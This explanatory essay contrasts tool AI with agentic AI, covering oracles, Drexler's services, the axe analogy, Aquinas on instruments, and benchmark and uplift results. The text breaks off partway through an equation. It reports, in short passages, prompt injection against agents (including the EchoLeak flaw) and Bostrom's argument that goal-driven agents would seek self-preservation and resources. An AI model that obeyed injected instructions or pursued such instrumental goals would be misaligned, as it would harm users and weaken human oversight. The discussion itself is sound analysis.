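# AI as a tool rather than an agent: the axe analogy, tool AI and comprehensive AI services

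## Tools, oracles, services and agents: what the words mean

One of the older questions in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm, is whether such a system is a tool that people use or an agent that pursues aims. The answer affects what one should worry about. Both can do harm by breaking or being misused, but an agent can also do harm by competently pursuing the wrong aim. Much of the argument depends on four words (tool, oracle, service and agent) that overlap in ordinary speech, but a single errand is enough to show how they differ.

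Suppose someone wants four days in Lisbon in May for under £900.

A tool is something a person uses for a purpose of their own, and it does nothing towards that purpose until the person uses it. A route finder, for example, takes a traveller's dates and budget and lists flights and trains with their prices. The traveller decides which to take, if any, and buys the tickets. The route finder is also an example of tool AI, an AI system that works out and reports options but leaves the choosing and acting to people. The phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Tools versus agents* quotes his contrast, in which a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action.

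An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. A traveller could use one to plan a four-day trip by asking whether the metro runs at midnight or what a good itinerary would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made oracles one of the "castes" of advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the calculator as a narrow oracle that is already superintelligent. Oracles and tool AI overlap, since an oracle does the same job as a route finder when someone asks it for the best itinerary. But an oracle is defined by what it outputs, and tool AI by who makes the decisions. A system is still an oracle even if the traveller does whatever it recommends and has more or less stopped deciding.

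An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler defines services as tasks performed to serve a client, which may be a person or another program. His model case is translation, which takes in text, returns text and then ends. A service may also act on the world, as when a hotel booking service charges a card, so not every service is tool AI. A traveller might use separate services to search flights, reserve a room and translate a message to the landlord, and either the traveller or a further service has to coordinate them. Drexler's larger proposal, comprehensive AI services, is that general capability could come from many such services, including services that develop new ones, without any single general agent.

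The last system arranges the whole trip from one instruction. It compares flights, pays and reserves the room, and if the airline cancels the return flight, it finds another and adds a hotel night. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, adjusting them to what happens. A script that buys the cheapest ticket every Monday at nine also acts unsupervised, but it is not an agent in this sense, because it would keep buying tickets even after an injury stopped the traveller from flying.

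The everyday sense of "tool" is narrower than this. Jon Dron, who researches learning and technology, sets five conditions in his essay *Just a metatool?*: a tool is an object, it has a purpose, it extends what some actor can do, the actor does something organised with it, and the result is a change in something other than the tool. A dish sponge meets all five, but Dron classes a dishwasher as an appliance because the machine organises the washing and the person only loads it. Generative AI fails for the same reason, and because it also uses tools, such as web crawlers and programming languages, Dron calls it a "metatool". Yet he also holds that these systems act on their users' intentions and have none of their own, so showing that something is not a tool is not enough to show that it has aims.

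### Degrees of agency

Few real systems fit neatly into one of these categories, and researchers disagree about where agency starts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's much stricter 1997 definition requires a system that acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, adopts no definition. It uses a loose cluster of properties that come in degrees, taken from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). Treating agency as a matter of degree is probably the sensible approach.

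Four features mainly distinguish an agent from a tool. The first is how open-ended a goal the system can take on. "Book this flight" leaves nothing to work out, "four days in Lisbon under £900" leaves a good deal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place systems that generate their own goals at the far end of the scale. The second is planning over many steps, where early choices constrain later ones: the hotel dates depend on the flights, which depend on the budget. The third is power to act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The fourth is work without supervision, for which they adapt the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their levels range from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task with no oversight.

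"Autonomy" has a second meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. A nightly backup program that runs unsupervised for years has no autonomy in that sense. For the trip, the relevant meaning is about supervision, specifically whether anyone checks before the money leaves the account.

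Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (their word for power to act), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can do). The systems are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; Waymo, which runs driverless cars; an earlier chatbot; and a later chatbot with access to software tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
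|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and both chatbots are now old. But the table shows that breadth and agency don't always go together. The car has the top score for autonomy and efficacy and ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for goal complexity, yet it can do little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss nearly any subject but couldn't make a booking.

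The efficacy column combines how much a system can change with where it acts, which can be a simulation, the physical world, or what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, where every effect passes through a human decision. A system that only observes scores 0 in any environment. One with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as the driverless car. An adviser whose recommendations everybody follows could therefore score very high without acting on the physical world directly, so advice is not necessarily harmless.

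### From language model to agent

Most of the new agents are built around a language model, which begins as a predictor, a model trained only to estimate how probable statements or events are. Developers run a neural network over a very large amount of text and adjust it until it estimates well which word fragment comes next. To produce text, software picks a likely fragment, appends it, and runs the model again. Given the opening words of a travel article, such a model continues the article rather than carrying out a task.

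Reinforcement learning comes next: training a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The model attempts a task many times over, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give the standard formula for what the training tries to make as large as possible:

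$$\text{average of}\quad r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action at step zero, $r_1$ the reward at step one, and so on, while $\gamma$, a number at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average covers everything that might happen when the system follows its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for a confirmed booking at step ten, the booking adds $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, to the sum. The searches and comparisons along the way bring no reward directly, but they become more likely because they lead to the booking, so training on outcomes can produce long chains of steps that look purposeful. Such training is not strictly necessary, as Qi and colleagues point out, since some agentic systems rely on prompting alone.

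The harness lets the model act. It is the ordinary software that feeds the model information, runs its commands and calls it again. For the Lisbon trip, the cycle goes roughly like this. The harness sends the model the traveller's request and a list of permitted commands. The model returns text that includes a command, such as a flight search for 9 May. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model then returns a command to reserve a seat, or to try the 10th because the 9th was too expensive. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final report, or until the money or computing time runs out. Qi and colleagues describe the cycle in five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn), where learning may just mean updating a memory store that later steps consult. They also list the parts of the harness that restrict the model: limited permissions,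 a sealed-off place to run code, logs, and a way for a person to approve an action or take over.

Without the harness, the same model, answering one message at a time, is close to an oracle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different agentic profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. So it makes little sense to debate whether a named model is a tool or an agent without knowing what it is connected to and what it may do unasked. A separate question is whether the trained model is itself goal-directed, meaning that its behaviour is best predicted by assuming it is pursuing some outcome. Researchers have proposed formal tests for this.

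### Why the difference matters for safety

The less speculative reason is that with tool AI, a person makes a decision before a mistake can take effect. A traveller who sees a twenty-minute connection in Madrid on a list of options will choose something else, but an agent may already have bought the ticket and booked a hotel to match. Qi and colleagues note that a small error early in a chain of steps can cascade into high-impact actions. Attackers can also exploit the absence of this human decision through "prompt injection", which hides instructions in material that a system reads, such as a web page or an email. Against a chatbot this may produce misleading text, but against an agent it can result in unauthorised commands. The survey's example is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user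 clicking on anything.

The more speculative reason comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and for years it shaped how the field imagined advanced AI. Bostrom described a single very capable agent that selects whatever actions best promote some final goal. He argued that a few intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal: staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. These are instrumental goals, which the agent wants as means and not for themselves. It needs no malice or survival instinct to want them. An agent cannot advance its goal once it is switched off, so if it compares outcomes well enough, it will tend to prefer those in which it stays on. On a smaller scale, an agent told to get the traveller to Lisbon whatever happens does better holding three refundable tickets than one, and better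 still with a larger credit limit.

The argument depends on the goal extending to the wider world and the future, and Drexler objects that it need not. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler replies that, if so, very high intelligence can also go with a bounded goal, such as translating one page, for which survival and extra resources are of no use. Such a system could know a great deal about the world without forming any strategy towards it.

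That seems correct about the page of translation, but it is less clear how far it extends. *Superintelligence 16*, from the same reading group, interprets Bostrom as saying that a powerful enough search for solutions is already more or less a goal, so a system that only proposes plans could still have an agent's problems. The same discussion records the opposite intuition, that nobody expects an agent to emerge inside a constraint solver, an ordinary program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. Both views may be right, but about searches of different strength.

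### Four things "AI is a tool" can mean

People argue over the sentence "AI is a tool" as though it made one claim. It can make at least four:

- a descriptive claim, about what present systems are;
- a predictive claim, about what people will build;
- a prescriptive claim, about what people should build;
- an attributive claim, about who answers for the result.

The evidence for each claim is different. One can check the descriptive claim by looking at a system's harness and behaviour. The predictive claim depends on costs and competition, the prescriptive one on risks and values, and the attributive one on law and ordinary morality.

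Some writers openly make several of these claims at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is "normal technology", call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. The blogger oliviahelens quotes that passage in *AI is Not Normal Technology* in order to dispute it. Drexler likewise says that his services model describes how developers already work and recommends that they continue. A reader can still accept one of these claims and reject another. Oliviahelens's post calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but grants that the policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

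The attributive claim is the easiest to accept without the others, and California has done so by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the legislature did not deny that some systems act on their own. But the section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Someone who agrees with this law can reject the descriptive claim, believing that the Lisbon agent really did choose the flight, and still hold that people must answer for the choice exactly as they would for a tool.

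Which people are responsible is a separate question. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which its user can turn into a weapon or swing carelessly, and distinguishes it from a system designed to do harm. The hammer comparison tends to shift blame towards the user. The California section does not settle who is at fault, and it lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the agent books the wrong month, the firm that trained the model, the firm that wrote the harness and the employer who provided the company card can all blame one another, but they cannot blame the agent.

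## The axe analogy: why a powerful instrument is not called superhuman

Tristan Greene, a technology journalist, defended the descriptive claim, that present AI systems are tools, in a beginner's guide for The Next Web in May 2022. He argued that no machine has superhuman intelligence and suggested thinking of AI as something like an axe. An axe makes it easier to fell a tree, but it can't do anything without a person. It also has "superhuman resilience and tree-chopping skills", yet nobody would call it superhuman. Greene thinks the same is true of a program that finds cats in photographs very quickly or beats people at games.

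Greene spends only a few sentences on this. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes:

1. A person fells a tree more easily with an axe than without one.
2. An axe can do nothing without a person.
3. Nobody calls an axe superhuman, however well it cuts.
4. An AI system that beats people at a task is like an axe, because it needs a person in order to do anything and because it wins by speed or chance and not by intelligence.
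5. Things that are alike in these ways deserve the same description.
6. So an AI system that beats people at a task is not superhuman.

The axe example compares a person who has the tool with a person who lacks it, while in Greene's examples of chess and Go, the machine plays against the person. Researchers need different experiments to measure how much better people do with a machine and how well the machine does alone.

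An axe does nothing without a person to guide every stroke. An AI system needs someone to start its work, but it may not need anyone to guide it. Once someone has written the instruction and paid for the computing, an agent running in a harness can continue without them.

Greene is right that people don't call axes "superhuman", but the axe's dependence on a person can't be the whole reason. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, observes that we don't talk about "superhuman cheetahs" either, though a cheetah outruns every person alive without help. If people withhold the word from cheetahs as well as axes, then whether a machine needs a user doesn't decide whether the word applies to it.

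### Speed, chance and unsolved mathematics

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, particularly on a factual claim. Greene wrote that no machine could outperform a typical person at any task, "with the exceptions of digital speed and chance". His example of speed is counting the cats in a pile of ten million photographs. Software can do this in seconds, with some loss of accuracy, while people would need years. On a smaller set, though, he held that no neural network could consistently beat a group of schoolchildren, because a child still recognises a cat dressed as a clown, while a model that never saw costumed cats in training may miss all of them.

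Greene argues that a program can win at Go, and can correctly guess a stranger's politics from a photograph more often than people can, by sticking to probabilities and predicting what comes next.

This part of the claim was already weak in 2022. Greene lists chess among tasks with hidden information, but both players can see the whole board. He also says that an AI can in theory imagine all the possible moves. No program does this in practice because there are far too many continuations, so a strong program has to judge which lines are worth examining. Greene could reply that the computer's advantage is still speed, since it examines many more lines than a person. But a computer does everything through many fast steps, so an exception for speed wide enough to cover chess will cover any success a machine could have, and then the claim can't be false.

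A fairer test is whether people would catch up if they had more time. They clearly would with the cat photographs. Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians have already spent decades on some problems.

*FrontierMath*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that AI systems still found high-school mathematics a challenge in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 were solving problems that the setters had meant only for top experts. Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch's main mathematics benchmark. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a revised version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, and the main scores come from the 41 that are private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this tier. That works out at 40 of the 41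 problems. The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

Somebody already knew the answers to those problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead uses unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website that tracks them listed 652 as still open, and Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a persuasive but faulty proof gets no credit. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

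That result beats a typical person, who would score zero with any amount of time, so Greene's claim, which was about typical people, no longer holds. The comparison with mathematicians as a profession is mixed. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, including solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so most of the progress came from outside the benchmark's own runs. However, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that models must write the proof in Lean as well as find it, so a low score may understate what they can work out.

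Single cases are better evidence of whether speed is the explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes a model that took about 80 minutes to find a solution to Erdős problem 1196. The mathematician Terence Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. He thought this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the one problem. Kevin Barreto, who said he would soon be joining OpenAI, called the technique a creative step that people had overlooked despite years of work. Formal checking was still under way at the time of the report, and Barreto is not a neutral witness. But if their account is right, mathematicians had plenty of time to solve the problem and lacked a necessary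 idea.

Selective reporting could still make chance successes look like ability. A company that tries a model on hundreds of problems and announces only the three it solves will look better than it should. Epoch built the Erdős benchmark partly because the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies that disclosed little about their experiments, whereas a fixed list of problems shows the failures too. Even so, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) judged that by July AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions" to research mathematics, and gave the unit distance problem as an example. The newest claims are also the most contested. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a proposed solution that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours, and the dispute over how much of it was due to earlier human research.

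### A superhuman performance or a superhuman being

The analogy may still hold without the factual claim about speed and chance. Greene grants that the axe's chopping is superhuman but denies that the axe is, so he uses the word in two senses, one for a performance and one for the thing that performs. The analogy can show only that a superhuman performance doesn't make the thing that performs it superhuman. That supports the conclusion that an AI system is not a superhuman *being*. But Greene's article opens by denying that any machine is capable of "superhuman feats of intelligence", and a feat is a performance. The analogy doesn't support that denial, which rested on the factual claim.

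Vallor argues that "superhuman" should describe beings, and that it means "human, but more so". In her view, Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts as people do, only more intensely. His flying and heavy lifting don't make him superhuman, since a rocket can fly and a forklift can lift heavy things. She says present AI systems have no consciousness or feelings, so they can't have more of them than we do.

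Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns about losing control of advanced AI, at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this definition treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. If beating people at one task were enough, she adds, machines would have been superhuman since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke a code faster than people could. Bengio asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why silicon couldn't perform the same computations. Vallor allows that brains might compute, but she rejects the idea that playing with a child or making a work of art is a matter of finding the most efficient solution.

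*Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023), which argues for calling AI a tool or an instrument, sets a similarly high standard. To be a collaborator, an AI system would have to behave "in all important respects" as a human collaborator does. The paper also suggests that self-interest encourages grander words such as "supertool", since universities, companies and the media all gain when AI looks different in kind from other tools.

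Vallor seems right about how people talk about aeroplanes. But "superhuman strength" is also ordinary English, and people who use the phrase don't mean that the strong thing also has human feelings such as grief. Bengio's definition is vague, as she says, because it doesn't specify what counts as a task, but he is free to stipulate a definition. Their disagreement matters rather little for safety. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems in critical infrastructure are dangerous and that governments urgently need to control them. A system that is better than any person at breaking into computers can do the same damage whether or not it has an inner life.

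Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. This is too strong, because someone who is ahead of you on every dimension is smarter than you, and one can always compare performance on a single task. But the variety of dimensions is a good reason to name the task when calling a system superhuman. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adopts the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in a few uses and far below people elsewhere. The term lets one praise a program's number theory without implying anything about its other abilities.

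### Aquinas's axe

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas also used the example of an axe, to explain how a sacrament could bring about grace if only God can cause grace. He answered in the *Summa Theologica* that a cause can be principal or instrumental. A principal cause works by the power of its own form, as a fire heats things by its own heat. An instrumental cause works only through the motion that the principal agent gives it, so the effect resembles the agent and not the instrument. For example, a couch made with an axe resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe.

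Aquinas held that an instrument has two actions. An axe cuts by its own sharpness, which the carpenter doesn't supply, and it makes a couch as the instrument of a craft. The axe makes the couch by cutting, so the two actions are not separate events. The whole couch comes from both the carpenter's skill and the axe's cutting. The encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Causality* describes the instrument as "moved and elevated" by the principal cause. Without the carpenter's direction, the axe's sharpness would only split wood. The end is also the carpenter's, since the principal cause uses the instrument to reach an end of its own, as Frost (2022) explains in *Efficient Causes Which Act through Another Cause’s Power*.

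This is a better argument than Greene's, because it doesn't require the instrument to be worse than a person at anything. No carpenter can cut oak with bare hands, but the axe is still an instrument. A model's own action could likewise exceed what any mathematician can do, and the model could still be an instrument, so the FrontierMath scores don't refute this version of the analogy. This version does require that the instrument acts only when an agent moves it, and that the result takes its form from that agent.

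Andrew Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, draws six features of instruments from Aquinas and the later Thomist tradition and uses them to describe machine learning, with its human makers and users in the primary position. He defines an instrument partly by the fact that it acts only because an agent moves it. He says the tradition does not dismiss instruments, since it recognises that people can do things with them that they couldn't do otherwise. He concludes, in Aquinas's phrase, that "tools are for the worker", meaning that people should treat them as means to human ends. This conclusion is prescriptive, and someone could accept it while doubting his description of machine learning.

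There is some reason to doubt that the axe analogy fits AI. In the Erdős runs, a person starts the model and in that sense moves it, but for the next three days nobody does anything that resembles swinging an axe. The condition about form is even harder to meet. A carpenter knows what the couch will look like before making the first cut. Whoever gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro chose the goal, which was a solution, but according to Barreto no mathematician had thought of the method.

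A defender of the instrumental view can also credit the mathematicians who wrote the texts the model learned from and the engineers who trained it, since Davison counts makers as well as users. The Decoder's own comment on the case was that new knowledge can lie hidden in data people already have. This reply has some merit, but it changes the theory. The principal agent is now a crowd of authors, engineers and users, none of whom had the design in mind, and the effect resembles its agent only very loosely.

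Aquinas used "instrument" in two senses. In the strict sense, the mover gives the instrument no source of motion of its own, as with a carpenter's saw. In the wider sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else while another moves it, even if it also moves itself. This covers the human mind in relation to God and a messenger in relation to his king, and Aquinas says expressly that being an instrument in this sense need not exclude freedom. So a person who says that AI is an instrument should say which sense they mean. In the wider sense, the claim may well be true of a system that books flights, negotiates with hotels and changes its plans, and it would not count against calling that system an agent.

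### Counting tools as part of human ability

Greene and Aquinas both separate the person from the axe and ask what each contributes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, consider the person and the tool together. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", but they don't mean that its effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors from before technology because of accumulated tools, not better brains. They see AI as another of those tools.

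On this way of counting, a chess program should be compared with a person who also has a chess program, and the machine's lead disappears. If anything is superhuman, it is the person with the tool. The essay also argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to economic effects, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every FrontierMath result without changing their view. The philosopher Andy Clark makes a related claim about understanding in *Mind Unlimited*. No training will teach a cat quantum theory, but people build cognitive tools, from calculators to ChatGPT, and Clark thinks this makes the scope of human understanding potentially unlimited.

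The addition works as long as the person contributes something. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives defer to AI systems on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. The post reasonably asks whether "normal technology" is still the right name for that. If an executive approves every recommendation without being able to judge any of them, the pair is only as capable as the machine, because the person adds only approval. Clark's claim has the same limit. A mathematician who works through the proof of problem 1196 understands more than before, but someone who only files a certificate that the proof is valid has the result and learns very little.

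*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step, the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. This objection seems sound, because a new kind of thing can also spread slowly. But it doesn't affect the point about tools and power, which would hold however quickly AI's effects arrived.

A woodcutter doesn't worry that an axe will fell the tree without him, but at least one person working on the Erdős problems has worried that AI might finish his projects first. Quanta Magazine describes van Doorn, who does mathematics outside his day job and left the first comment on the web page for one of the problems in October 2025. He recalls thinking that he was still better at mathematics than an AI but might not be for long, and that if he wanted to finish his projects, "and I want them to be mine", he should do so now.

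### A calculator, a chess engine, an autopilot and a hired woodcutter

A calculator is one of the best fits for Greene's analogy. It gives one result for each calculation entered, and a person with enough time and paper would work out the same result by hand. The guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still lists the calculator as a narrow superintelligence, but that label describes its performance, and Greene could agree with it.

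Like an axe, a chess engine does nothing until someone uses it. But the engine chooses the moves, whereas the woodcutter decides where the axe falls. Suppose a weak player cheats at a tournament by secretly copying an engine's moves. An expert would recognise the engine's play in the game, so by Aquinas's test of resemblance the player has become the instrument. Yet only the player wants the prize. The principal cause is therefore the engine if the effect in question is the game, and the player if it is the prize money.

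An autopilot is a difficult case for the idea that an instrument acts only when moved. Dron counts many power tools as tools even though they do some of the work autonomously, because a person is still doing something with them. A pilot sets a heading and a height and may then leave the autopilot alone for hours while it corrects for gusts that nobody in the cockpit notices. Aquinas could cover part of this with another of his examples, the arrow that keeps flying to its mark after it leaves the bow because an archer aimed it. But an autopilot, unlike an arrow, can adjust for a crosswind. It chooses small movements of the controls to reach a goal and changes them according to what happens, so in a thin sense it is an agent. Most people would still call it a tool, probably because it has so little to choose between and the pilot can switch it off, but neither reason appears in Greene's argument.

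Suppose a landowner hires a woodcutter who fells the landowner's trees only when asked, works towards the landowner's purpose and does the job far better than the landowner could. He is an instrument in Aquinas's wide sense, like the king's messenger. Dron thinks people can occasionally be tools, and mentions call-centre workers who follow a script as one of the less clear cases. But the woodcutter also has aims of his own. He may refuse to fell a tree with a nest in it, or sell some of the timber for himself, so the landowner has to consider what he wants as well as whether he can do the job. With an axe, checking the blade is enough. To find out whether a trained AI system has aims of its own in anything like this way, we have to look at its training and behaviour. Knowing that somebody gave it the job doesn't settle the question.

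## Measuring a machine with a user and without one

A capability score describes whatever took the test, which may be a model by itself, a model in its harness, or a model with a person. The same model can get very different scores in these three arrangements.

Let $P$ be how well a person does a task alone, $M$ how well the machine does it alone, and $B$ how well the two do it together. Uplift is $B-P$, or how much better people do the task with the machine than without it. The difference $B-M$ is what the person adds to the machine. For an axe, $M$ is zero, and Greene's claim that a machine can't do anything without a person implies that $M$ is zero for AI too. Few studies measure all three, so it helps to know which one a published number refers to.

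### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and then compare the results. If people chose for themselves, the more able ones might all choose the same group, which would skew the comparison.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial of beginners doing biology in a physical laboratory. Language models do well on written tests of virology, and the worry was that they might help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI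 as well as the web, and 76 to have only the web, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but even that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

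With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that models help modestly, but the interval also includes some harm and more than a doubling of the success rate.

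The models are also old. Participants began with models from the generation of o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

Why did models that beat experts on written tests help so little? One likely reason is that a beginner can't recognise a wrong answer and doesn't know what to ask next. For the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to watch than to read about. So the low score belongs to a beginner with a model, and a trained biologist might have got much more from the same software. Skilled users in another field apparently do. METR, a research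 organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic in 2026 and found that much of its recent speed-up came from researchers using models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The trial can't show whether AI does nothing without a person, because its design left the models no way to act. They could only produce text, and participants had to do the lab work. $M$ was therefore zero from the start, so the models were bound to look like an axe. They also appeared to give participants little help.

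### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model without a user. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two runs used different harnesses, which determine what a model keeps from one call to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

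The two best scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. ARC Prize published the scores for every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
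| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with no reasoning effort, the adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

TNW also corrects its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain. OpenAI had reason to dislike the lower number, because it had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's results. But ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses and now publishes both scores. The Standard harness is better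 for ranking models from different companies, while the adapter is probably closer to what a customer could run.

Nobody guided the model in either run. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public, and in the adapter harness Astra, at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It explored, worked out the goal and reached it. People did build the harness, which helps the model as a handle helps an axe head, but unlike an axe, the model in its harness works without a user. The result doesn't show that the model can find worthwhile goals in the world, since the designers had put a definite goal in each game. ARC Prize also says that the games, with their fixed rules, lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

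### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures what a system can do alone in units of human work. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes alone at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
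2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
3. It connects the model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and then gives the model six attempts at each task in the main set.
4. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.
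5. It fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, and reads off the time at which the predicted success rate is 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic curve, which one can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

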